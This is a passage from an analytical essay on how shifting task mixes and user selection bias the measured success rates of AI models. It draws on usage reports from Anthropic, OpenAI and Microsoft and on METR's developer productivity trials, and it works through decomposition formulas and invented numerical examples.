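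### Matching across companies' models

Users also choose between companies' models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combined data from OpenRouter with records of firms' use of Microsoft Azure. On OpenRouter, programmers used models that scored close to the best available on a benchmark index, while users mostly chose much weaker ones for role-play and translation.

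Individual firms did little of this matching. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still used a single model for over 90% of their usage. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as firms trying out alternatives rather than regularly using different models for different tasks. If OpenRouter's customers behave similarly, tasks and models are matched mostly because customers with different work choose different models. Comparing raw success rates would then mean comparing different customers as well as different tasks.

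What people use models for differs much more between companies than between Opus and Sonnet. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming and technology made up more than 80% of Claude's use on OpenRouter, while role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds of DeepSeek's. A difference in their success rates would be weak evidence of which model is better, because role-play has no standard comparable to the tests a program can fail.

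Users also make these choices for reasons other than expected competence. Aubakirova's team suggests that people use open models for role-play partly because these models have fewer content restrictions, and price matters too. Programming often made up more than 80% of the use of xAI's models until late November 2025, when role-play and academic requests increased. At the same time, some consumer apps were offering an xAI model for free, which probably brought in many people who weren't developers. The change in users and requests alone could have changed a success rate for xAI's models that month.

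## How the task mix changed across Anthropic's reports, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's averages for Claude.ai show that tasks became slightly easier between November 2025 and February 2026, although people might be expected to bring harder tasks as models improve. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 between those months and Opus 4.6 around the time of the February sample. The averages cover a changing group of users on one of several products, so average difficulty could fall even if every user brought harder tasks than before.

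The table combines figures from Appel and colleagues' September 2025 and January 2026 reports and Anthropic's March 2026 report. Task value is the average hourly wage of US workers who do the task.

| Claude.ai | Jan 2025 | Mar 2025 | Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most common tasks | 21% | | 23% | 24% | 19% |
| Computer and mathematical tasks | 37% | 40% | 37% | 34% | 35% |
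| Educational tasks | 9% | 11% | 13% | 15% | |
| Directive use | 27% | | 39% | 32% | |
| Personal use | | | | 35% | 42% |
| Coursework | | | | 19% | 12% |
| Average task value per hour | | | | $49.30 | $47.90 |
| Schooling needed to understand prompts | | | | 12.2 years | 11.9 years |

### Signs of more ambitious requests in 2025

Some changes during 2025 suggest that people were asking Claude to do more. From January to August, creating new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% of use, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. Appel and colleagues suggest that more reliable models may have left users with less to fix. But 3.4 percentage points of the rise in new code came from a single O*NET task, "write new programs or modify existing programs", which also covers changes to existing code.

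Directive use, where people hand over a task with little back-and-forth, rose from 27% to 39% and then fell to 32%. These shifts may be partly due to changes in the model that classified the conversations. Automation, the broader category that includes directive use, rose from 41% in January to 49% in August, when Claude Sonnet 4 was the classifier. When the team reran the August data with the older Sonnet 3.7, the figure was 45%, a difference half the size of the rise. The November figure, from Sonnet 4.5, was also 45%, so the fall after August was no larger than the gap between the two classifiers on the August data.

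Some of the rise in directive use seems to be real. It remained when the team used the older classifier, and it appeared across many occupational categories, so a change in task mix doesn't explain it. But a directive request can be easy, such as a request to translate a paragraph into French.

New features also led people to bring new tasks. After Anthropic added web search in March 2025, the share of use that involved searching databases and other sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49%. In terms of the selection rule, web search raised *q* for tasks that Claude could hardly have done without it, but these tasks were still too rare to change the average much.

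### Why the average conversation became simpler

The task mix changed little between November and February. Task value fell by about 3%, and the schooling needed to understand a prompt fell by about 2%. The estimated time for a person to do the task alone fell by two minutes, from about three hours. By contrast, Claude judged users slightly less able to do their tasks without AI, which would suggest harder tasks.

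School holidays account for part of the shift toward personal use. In November, 46% of conversations were for work, 19% for coursework and 35% for personal use. Coursework's share then fell to 12%, which Anthropic attributes partly to winter breaks. If the only change had been fewer coursework conversations, personal use would have risen to 38%, so the decline in coursework explains about three points of the seven-point rise.

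Casual new users probably explain some of the other four points. In February, 44% of the newest users' conversations were personal, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. Because that gap is only six points, about two-thirds of all conversations would have to shift from year-old accounts to new ones to raise the overall personal share by four points. That much change in three months seems unlikely, so existing users may also have brought more personal tasks.

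In its June report, Anthropic found that personal use went from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. Weekends can't explain the rise in personal use between the November and February samples, though, because both ran from a Thursday to the following Thursday and so included one weekend each.

Anthropic also says that coding moved from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code accounts for much of the traffic. This can lower the average task value on Claude.ai even if users bring the same tasks to Claude overall. Suppose a group of users has 40 coding tasks worth $60 an hour and 60 other tasks worth $40 an hour, for an average of $48. If they move ten of the coding tasks to Claude Code, their average on Claude.ai falls to $46.67. Average task value did rise among API users.

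The published shares give mixed support for this explanation. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 34% of Claude.ai use in November and 35% in February, so coding doesn't seem to have declined over those months. Yet the March report says their share had fallen by 18% since August, which would bring it to about 30%. The two figures may measure different things, but the mismatch is a reason not to read much into one- or two-point changes in the table.

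Moving to Claude Code also changes how large a coding task appears in the data. Claude Code splits the work into smaller API calls, which Anthropic labels as separate tasks. A developer who moves from asking Claude.ai for one function to asking Claude Code for a whole program has brought a harder task, but the Claude.ai data lose a coding conversation and the API data gain many small records. (The growth of tasks given to coding agents is the subject of the next section.)

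One-week samples can also miss seasonal changes. On April 14, 2026, the day before the US tax deadline, tax-related requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The June report replaced the weekly samples with continuous sampling, but it combined chat with Cowork, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

### New users and changing habits on ChatGPT

OpenAI's data are better for testing whether new users change the task mix, because researchers could group people by when they joined. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used AI models to classify about 1.1 million messages sent from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

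Groups of users who joined later had a higher share of non-work messages, but the share also rose within each group. Among people who had joined by mid-2024, the share stayed close to that of all users. The team concludes that the change came mainly from existing users and less from new ones.

Daily work messages on ChatGPT more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million, while other messages grew eightfold. The share of work can therefore fall even as people bring much more of it, including harder tasks. Anthropic's series consists only of shares, so we can't tell from it whether the same thing happened on Claude.ai.

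The mix within a group can also change even if each person keeps bringing the same kind of task. Suppose one person sends ten work messages a day and another sends ten personal ones. If the second person starts sending 30, the non-work share rises from 50% to 75%. Chatterji's team found that messages per active user grew in every group, which could explain some of the change.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) instead followed individuals, 11,905 people who appeared to be new users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. It also analyzed a separate sample of conversations from the same months, in which simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2%, while more complex information gathering rose from 12.7% to 19.2% and text generation from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users changed much less. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute most of the overall change to people who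 joined later and behaved differently from the start.

New Copilot users brought more complex tasks, while new Claude users brought simpler ones. The difference may be due to who was already using each product. Copilot began within a search engine and probably attracted many people with quick questions, whereas Claude's early users included many programmers. An analyst therefore can't tell from an increase in new users alone whether the average task will get harder or easier.

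Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot's task completion rate rose by only 0 to 2% over individual users' histories, about a third of the change in the overall sample. Their measure of completion is weak, since two human judges agreed on only 62% of the conversations they checked. In the other dataset they studied, the classifier often labeled a task incomplete because the user had only said something like "Hi", so a rise in completion could mean that more people arrived with a definite request.

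There is some evidence that individuals use AI for a wider range of tasks over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that participants began with a narrow set of uses and gradually turned to ChatGPT for more sensitive topics, including physical and mental health. These tasks have higher stakes, but ChatGPT isn't necessarily more likely to fail at them.

### ChatGPT's task mix in 2026

OpenAI has since published a monthly series called Signals. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*, writing fell from 34.1% of consumer messages in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026, while requests for information rose from 16.7% to 20.2%. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that coding help had fallen to 4.6%. As with Claude.ai, the drop doesn't show that people were using AI less for programming, because Signals excludes OpenAI's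 coding agent, Codex.

Work made up 32.2% of messages in Signals in September 2026, compared with 27% in the earlier study in June 2025. This may be a real recovery, or it may come from comparing two sources whose results can differ even for the same months. From July 2024 to mid-2025, requests for information rose by ten points in the study and 1.6 points in Signals, although both used the same classification prompts. They sampled messages differently, but it isn't clear why the results differ so much.

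Work on ChatGPT also became more varied. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) introduced data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. Search Engine Journal reports that in the 74 countries with data for every quarter, the ten most common activities fell from an average of 56.0% of work messages at the start of 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026. The ten most common tasks on Claude.ai also lost share between November and February.

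Consumer data miss much of the work people do with AI. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) warns that its figures understate workplace use because they exclude business accounts and Codex. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT Enterprise grew rapidly through March 2026 because new firms adopted it and existing customers used it more. If employees use these accounts for their hardest work, the average task on consumer accounts will look easier.

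### Splitting a change into performance and mix

When the task mix changes, a change in the observed success rate reflects both how well the system does each kind of task and how often people bring each kind. The hundred invented tasks from the first section can show how to separate these two effects. Suppose the cautious users get a better model and respond by bringing more medium and hard tasks.

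| Class of task | Potential tasks | Old model succeeds | New model succeeds | Brought before | Brought now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 90% | 95% | 36 | 36 |
| Medium | 30 | 60% | 80% | 15 | 27 |
| Hard | 30 | 20% | 50% | 3 | 21 |
| All | 100 | 60% | 77% | 54 | 84 |
| Observed success rate | | | | 77.8% | 78.9% |

With the new model, the average success rate over all potential tasks rises by 17 percentage points, but the observed rate rises by only about one because hard tasks now make up 25% of the tasks users bring, up from 6%.

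Let *a* be the old share of brought tasks in class *k* and *b* the new share, and let *p* and *p′* be the old and new success rates. The change in observed success is then

$$\sum_k a_k\,(p'_k - p_k) + \sum_k (b_k - a_k)\,p'_k.$$

The first sum is the effect of better performance with the old mix. On the original 54 tasks, the new model would succeed 88.3% of the time, 10.6 points more than the old model. The second sum is the effect of the harder mix, which lowers success by 9.4 points, from 88.3% to 78.9%. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates between populations with different age structures.

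The split between task mix and performance depends on which change comes first in the calculation. The old model would have succeeded on 62.9% of tasks in the new mix. If the mix changes first, the harder tasks subtract 14.9 points and better performance adds 16.1. Averaging the two orders gives about −12.2 points for mix and 13.3 for performance. All the splits add up to the same small rise, so an analyst should say which one they used.

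None of the performance figures equals the 17-point improvement across all potential tasks. The 10.6 figure is the lowest because it gives the most weight to easy tasks, where the old model had little room to improve. Recovering the 17 points would require reweighting the results by each kind of task's share of all potential tasks.

The number of successes shows the improvement more clearly. In this example it rises from 42 to about 66, even though the success rate hardly changes. A count can also rise because more people join, so it is most informative for a fixed group of users.

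### Data for a real split

For Claude, this calculation would require each O*NET task's share of conversations and its success rate in both periods. Appel and colleagues released data on task success with the January report, and Anthropic published another dataset in March. If both include success rates for each O*NET task, researchers could already do the calculation for November to February. They would also need the same model to judge success in both samples, since a stricter judge would lower the measured success rate even if Claude performed equally well.

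The January report gives a rough idea of how much the task mix might matter. Claude succeeded on 78% of requests about managing everyday life and 61% of those about software development. If 7% of all conversations had shifted from software to everyday life, the overall success rate would have risen by 1.2 points without any improvement in Claude. The actual shift was from coursework to personal use, so its effect depends on how often Claude succeeds at coursework. But the change in task mix may have raised the observed success rate between these reports, unlike in the hundred-task example.

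But if all hundred invented tasks fell under a single broad O*NET task, the formula would count the entire one-point rise as a change in performance and none of it as a change in task mix. Finer categories would help if each contained enough conversations for a reliable success rate.

The ChatGPT study, which allows a rough split by topic, used a classifier to look for signs of satisfaction in the user's next message. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. Among interactions with a clear user reaction, the share rated good therefore rose from about 75% to at least 80%.

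Chatterji and colleagues give the ratios by topic as averages over the whole period. These ratios work out to about 63% good for multimedia, 73% for technical help and 88% for self-expression, the highest-rated topic. If the other topics lie between 73% and 88%, and users are equally likely to react in every topic, the changes in topic shares from July 2024 to July 2025 would have raised or lowered the overall figure by little more than two percentage points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have happened within topics, though it could reflect easier requests as well as better answers. Monthly ratings for each topic would make the estimate more precise.

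A company could measure the performance effect without sorting tasks by giving the new model a random sample of the requests people had made to the old one, then grading both models' answers by the same standard. In the hundred-task example, this would produce the new model's 88.3% directly. The test would work best for requests that need only one answer, because in longer conversations the user's later messages respond to what the old model said and may not make sense after a different answer.

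## Larger tasks for coding agents as models improve

Anthropic's own engineers, a more stable group than the users of a public product, gave Claude Code harder tasks as the models improved. The success rate rose where Anthropic measured it, even though harder tasks should lower it. One explanation is that the models improved faster than the tasks got harder.

### What engineers hand over

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). These employees tended to give Claude work that was tedious, self-contained or easy to check, and code whose quality mattered little, such as throwaway scripts. They also gave it simple jobs in areas they didn't know well. They kept for themselves high-level decisions and designs that depended on taste or on knowing the organization. One engineer said they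 probably wouldn't bother using Claude for a task that takes less than ten minutes.

Few of these rules concern whether Claude would succeed. In the selection rule, easy checking lowers *C*, and tedium raises *B* because people value being spared the work. Stakes require another term. If *H* is the harm that a failure does, the user should bring the task when

$$q \times B > C + (1-q) \times H.$$

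The hour-long report in the first section was worth giving to Claude only if the chance of success was above 17%. If a failure would also take five hours to repair, the chance would have to be above 86%. People who follow this rule give Claude risky work only when they are nearly sure it will succeed, so Claude may look more reliable on important code than on throwaway code.

Some engineers are less selective. One said they almost always let Claude try a coding problem first, so a log of their sessions would cover nearly all their potential coding tasks. Another occasionally solved problems without Claude that it could easily have handled, to stay in practice. That habit alone would make the observed success rate too low.

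Respondents also estimated that 27% of their work with Claude was work they wouldn't otherwise have done, such as building dashboards, writing documentation and making small repairs. They reported using Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, so this additional work would make up about 16% of all their work. Growth in use therefore overstates how much of their old work the engineers handed over to Claude.

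The survey wasn't anonymous, and people with strong feelings about Claude may have been more likely to answer. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and benefits if customers believe it can take on larger jobs.

### Harder tasks from February to August 2025

Anthropic also analyzed 200,000 of its staff's Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. The complexity scale runs from 1 (basic edits) to 5 (work that would take an expert weeks or months). A tool call is an action such as editing a file or running a command.

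| Internal Claude Code use | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average complexity | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Longest chain of tool calls without a human | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns per transcript | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Implementing new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Designing or planning code | 1.0% | 9.9% |

Tasks scoring around 3.2 included finding out why a Python program couldn't load a module. Those around 3.8 included building and tuning a caching system, which stores results so a program doesn't have to recompute them.

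A newer model might read more files before making an edit, which would lengthen the chain of tool calls even if the request were the same. The changes in task complexity and type are therefore better evidence that people were bringing different work. The tenfold rise in design's share is especially informative because engineers said they usually kept design for themselves. It fits their description of the boundary between the work they delegate and the work they keep as a "moving target" that they renegotiate as models improve.

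Like the ChatGPT figures, these are shares, so a drop in one kind of task doesn't show that engineers gave Claude Code fewer tasks of that kind. Anthropic adds that teams may have adopted the tool for different purposes over those months.

### How long people let agents work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers customers as well as staff, measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this barely changed. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

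A small number of ambitious users could have produced that increase. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of task size, because a faster model or an agent that divides the work among several subagents finishes the same job sooner.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that people returning from the holidays may have replaced hobby projects with more narrowly defined work. If so, holiday projects may also have lengthened some turns in late December.

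As people gained experience with Claude, they let it act without asking permission more often, from about 20% of sessions among those with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750. They also interrupted it more often, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to watching for trouble. It also notes that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more correction.

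These comparisons include only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the study in February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted Claude more from the start, so comparing them with newcomers may overstate how much any one person changed.

Anthropic also measured Claude's success rate in its own staff's work. From August to December 2025, the rate doubled on the most difficult class of tasks, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The fall in interventions suggests that the success rate didn't rise because people were correcting Claude more often.

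Task selection could still account for part of the doubling. In August, engineers may have tried Claude on very hard tasks mainly when they were stuck themselves, and by December they may have used it for hard tasks of every kind. The later tasks would then have been easier on average, even within the same class. If engineers instead gave Claude harder tasks by December, the doubling understates the improvement.

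Claude judged both difficulty and success from the session itself, which adds another uncertainty. An easy job that goes badly can produce a long, complicated transcript and be classed among the hardest. This would lower the success rate in that class, especially in August, when more easy jobs presumably went badly.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It contrasts METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 with the longest Claude Code turns, which lasted about 42 minutes. As Anthropic acknowledges, METR's figure is based on how long tasks take humans, while the 42 minutes is Claude's running time. Claude might finish a job that takes a person five hours in 20 minutes, so the comparison doesn't show how many suitable tasks people chose not to give it.

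### More valuable tasks among customers

Users outside Anthropic have also shifted toward larger tasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, such as deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%.

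The team estimated what the work in each session would cost on a freelance marketplace. The average estimate rose by 27% over the period. It rose by about 43% for building software, 34% for operating software and 32% for fixing software, so a change in the kinds of work people brought can't be the main reason for the overall increase.

Among sessions that produced code, the share that were verified successes rose over the same months, both for people in software jobs and for everyone else. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user appeared to achieve their aim and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or code the user had committed to the project. Over the whole period, the share was 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for everyone else.

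The sample contains fewer than two sessions per person, so month-to-month comparisons are mostly between different people. The value estimates may also reflect Claude's work more than the user's request. If a user asks for a login page and a newer model also writes tests and documentation, the work would probably cost more on a freelance marketplace, even though the request was the same.

The study also leaves out sessions that run without a person taking part, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. If people increasingly give their largest jobs to agents running in the background, task size has grown more than the interactive sessions show.

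### Why the tasks grew

Among both staff and customers, tasks became more demanding while success rates rose. Greater model capability is the most convincing explanation. Growing trust would explain why people hand over harder tasks and intervene less, but not why more of those tasks succeed.

Trust probably contributed as well. Some engineers described starting with simple questions and gradually giving Claude more of their work. Anthropic also argues that capability alone would have made the longest turns jump in length when new models came out, whereas they grew smoothly. But people may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, so turn length could rise smoothly even if better models caused most of the increase.

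The effects of new product features are hard to separate from either cause. Anthropic says Claude Code improves daily, so people may give it longer jobs because it has become easier to supervise. Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing that setting.

Changes in staff matter more in the later data. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) used company records to study how AI changed jobs and hiring. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, so at least two-thirds of its staff at the end of that year were new. The share of junior employees in technical departments has fallen from 21% in early 2025 to 14%.

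The fall in the share of junior engineers could explain only a little of the rise in task complexity. If senior engineers' tasks scored one point higher than junior engineers' on the five-point scale, a drop of seven percentage points in the junior share would raise the average by 0.07. The average rose by 0.6 between February and August 2025 alone.

Other changes in who uses Claude Code could lower average task complexity. Coding sessions among non-technical employees rose from two a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. One sales representative spent three to four hours building a dashboard and a sales-tracking system. If such projects are simpler than engineers' projects, average complexity across the company could fall even if each group brought harder tasks than before.

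Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. For coding agents, they compared 192 engineers who adopted them with 74 who didn't. Following the same people removes the effect of new hires, but not the effect of who chose to adopt. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the researchers acknowledge that people with more ambitious projects may have had more reason to start using agents. In that case, large projects could have led engineers to adopt agents, rather than the other way around.

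Pressure at work could lead people to give an AI model tasks they expect it to fail. In *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one Anthropic employee describes an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Such pressure may raise Claude's failure rate in usage data but make the data more representative, because people give Claude tasks they would otherwise do without it.

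Limited attention can also lead users to assign larger tasks. By August 2026, employees' agents were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. For someone with a 40-hour week, that is 240 agent hours, more than the 168 hours in a week, so the agents must often run in parallel. The ratio therefore reflects the number of agents as much as the size of their tasks. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

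A person with several idle agents has reason to choose the tasks that replace the most work per minute of attention. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time at a fix that would take an engineer 20 minutes, and the engineer spends five minutes explaining and checking it. The agent replaces an average of 3.6 minutes of work per minute of attention. If it succeeds half the time at an eight-hour task that needs 40 minutes of attention, it replaces an average of six. Choosing the larger task makes better use of the engineer's attention, but it would lower the observed success rate even if the model stayed the same.

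This works only if people can check large tasks that quickly. Hochstein reports the study's estimate that an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read a week of agent output. They can't read it all, so instead of handing over only what is easy to check, they may be starting to rely on automated tests and agents that review other agents' work.

### How a delayed response changes success rates

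If people take time to respond to a better model, the success rate rises at first and then falls as they give it harder tasks. In the invented debugging example from the section on the nineteen-hour estimate, the new model succeeds on 95% of small fixes and 60% of large ones, and large fixes eventually rise from 20% of requests to 60%.

Suppose that users close about two-thirds of that gap in six weeks and keep adjusting in the same way. After *t* weeks,

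$$\text{share of large fixes} = 60\% - 40\% \times e^{-t/6}.$$

The observed success rate is 95% minus 35 points times this share.

| Time | Large fixes | Observed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 78% |
| Release of new model | 20% | 88% |
| 2 weeks later | 31% | 84% |
| 4 weeks later | 39% | 81% |
| 8 weeks later | 49% | 78% |
| 24 weeks later | 59% | 74% |

An analyst who sampled the second week would report a gain of six percentage points, and one who sampled the 24th week would report a loss of four. Neither figure measures how much the model improved on either kind of fix. The rate ends below its starting point here because the change in requests is large. With a smaller change, the rate would lose only part of its earlier gain.

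In practice, another model may arrive before users have finished responding to the last. Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by less than three months. Suppose that the time horizon doubles every *T* months, that users choose task lengths suited to the models of *D* months ago, and that success depends only on task length relative to the horizon. Compared with the tasks they would bring if they responded at once, theirs are shorter by a factor of

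$$2^{-D/T}.$$

If the horizon doubles every four months and users are two months behind, their tasks are about 71% as long as they would be without the delay. This makes the success rate higher, but it doesn't keep rising, because task length and the horizon grow at the same rate. If progress sped up so that the horizon doubled every two months, the same delay would make tasks only half as long as they would be without it, and the success rate would rise. A rising success rate can therefore mean that progress is accelerating or that users are falling further behind.

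The evidence is mixed on how long users take to move to harder tasks after a new model is released. Anthropic's employees start on harder problems as soon as the model is available, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. But they have early access to new tools and work with the people who build them, so customers probably respond more slowly. The smooth growth in the longest turns suggests a gradual response, and automatic approval keeps increasing over hundreds of sessions.

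There is better evidence for the rise in success than for the later fall. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026) that Claude tends to struggle most on the most complex tasks people bring, so more of those tasks would lower its success rate. But among Claude Code customers, success increased between October and April while tasks became more valuable. Better model performance may have outweighed the effect of harder tasks, or users may not yet be bringing tasks as hard as the models can handle.

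Weekly success rates for people who already used Claude Code before a release would help distinguish these explanations. If Anthropic gave the new model to a random half of them first, the other half would show what would have happened without it. If success rates in the group with the new model rose and then fell as their tasks got larger, that would be good evidence of a delayed response.

The timing of a sample also affects comparisons between Anthropic's reports. The February 2026 sample of Claude.ai conversations covered one week around the release of Opus 4.6. If users take time to adjust their tasks to a new model, most conversations with Opus 4.6 that week would have involved tasks chosen with older models in mind, and its success rate would look higher than it would a few months later.

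## Developers who withheld tasks from METR's experiment

Even when an experiment randomizes whether people may use AI, its results can be biased if people choose which tasks to include. METR ran into this problem when it repeated a study of how AI affects experienced software developers. By late 2025, many developers no longer wanted to do some of their work without AI, so they left that work out of the experiment. These were probably the tasks that AI sped up most, and leaving them out made AI look less useful than it was.

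### A slowdown in early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the first trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, from open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

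The team fixed the task list before the coin flip to avoid a problem with some earlier experiments, which had counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed changes to a project). AI can raise these counts without more work getting done, because developers may write longer code or split one change into several.

Developers forecast that AI would cut their task time by 24%. Across 246 tasks, AI instead increased it by 19%, yet the developers still believed afterwards that AI had reduced it by 20%. Since they could always choose not to use AI, the slowdown suggests that they often used it on the wrong tasks.

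These results come from developers using early-2025 tools on projects they knew very well. METR asked them to split up any task that would take more than two hours, so the trial provides little evidence about giving an agent a large task all at once.

### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. It paid them $50 an hour, down from $150. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call the results an unreliable signal of AI's effect, mainly because more developers were declining to take part if it meant working without AI.

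When METR surveyed participating developers, 30% to 50% said they weren't submitting some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The share of tasks withheld could be much smaller than the share of developers who withheld them.

| Developers | Change in task time when METR allowed AI | Confidence interval |
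|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero. The returning developers had also agreed to work without AI again for a third of the pay, so they may not represent the original sixteen. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, criticized posts that presented the result as an 18% productivity boost. Even if the estimate were reliable, 18% less time per task would mean about 22% more tasks per hour.

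METR believes its new estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. It also believes, based on conversations with participants, that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025.

### Why random assignment didn't solve the problem

Random assignment makes the tasks done with AI similar, on average, to the tasks done without it. This keeps the comparison fair for the tasks developers submitted, but it provides no information about the tasks they didn't submit.

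The first section's covariance formula also applies here if we replace the chance of bringing a task to AI with the chance of submitting it to the experiment, and success with the saving from AI. When developers withhold the tasks that AI speeds up most, the covariance is negative and the measured saving is too small. The same preference can have the opposite effect on usage data, because a developer who expects AI to do a task quickly will bring it to Claude Code but won't submit it to a trial that may forbid AI.

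METR says that selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But withholding even a few tasks can greatly change the result if they are long. For example, a developer might have nine tasks that take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial will find no time saving. Across all ten tasks, AI would reduce the total time from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. The first trial compared logarithms of task times, which gives long and short tasks equal weight. That method would show a 21% saving across all ten tasks.

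The bias is downward only if developers have some idea of which tasks AI speeds up. Their forecasts in the first trial were badly wrong on average, but they may still have ranked tasks correctly. A difference as large as two hours versus 20 is also easy to notice.

Some developers left submitted tasks unfinished after the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. These unfinished tasks undermine even the comparison among submitted tasks. Suppose half of the submitted tasks take two hours by hand and half take ten, and AI halves both times. The average is six hours without AI and three with it. If developers abandon every ten-hour task they have to do by hand, the average without AI falls to two hours, and AI appears to make tasks take 50% longer.

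METR judged the dropouts a less severe problem than withheld tasks. It also found that developers had trouble recording their time when they worked on something else while an agent ran. Some developers said the finished work also differed, for example in how much documentation or testing they included, so the trial wasn't always comparing the time needed to produce the same thing.

### How much the pay cut mattered

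METR attributes the increase in selection mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI, but thinks the lower pay probably contributed. A simple calculation shows how the two could combine. Take a task that needs one hour with AI and *k* hours without it. The trial pays *r* dollars an hour, and the developer values an hour of their own time at *v* dollars. A developer who withholds the task spends one unpaid hour on it. One who submits it spends an average of (*k* + 1)/2 paid hours. If the developer would do the task either way and doesn't mind working by hand, submitting it is worthwhile when

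$$\frac{k-1}{k+1} < \frac{r}{v}.$$

If paid $150 an hour, a developer who values their time at $200 an hour has reason to submit any task that AI speeds up by less than seven times. At $50 an hour, the limit falls to about 1.7 times, so the pay cut could keep many more tasks out of the trial.

However, the 24% time saving that developers forecast in early 2025 corresponds to a speedup of only about 1.3 times. This is below both limits, so the lower pay alone wouldn't have led this developer to withhold a typical task then. The developer would also have had to expect a larger speedup, which fits METR's explanation.

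### One worker, two speedups

Even a trial with no withheld tasks would need to specify which mix of tasks it measured. Some developers told METR that they now attempted different types of tasks, ones that suited AI agents. The measured speedup could therefore be larger for their current work than for the work they did before they had AI.

A hypothetical worker without AI spends nine hours on one kind of task, A, and one hour on another, B. AI makes B ten times as fast but doesn't speed up A, so the same work takes 9 + 0.1 = 9.1 hours with AI, a speedup of about 1.1 times.

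With AI available, the worker instead spends five hours on each. The five hours on B produce what would have taken 50 hours without AI, so all ten hours produce what would have taken 55, a speedup of 5.5 times.

Both figures are correct. The first measures how much faster the worker could finish the old work, and the second measures how much longer the new work would take without AI. If the worker joined a trial but withheld every B task, the trial would show no speedup.

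Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give general formulas for the two speedups. Let *t* be the hours that one task of a given kind takes without AI, and *t′* the hours with it. If the worker used to do *n* tasks of that kind and now does *n′*, then

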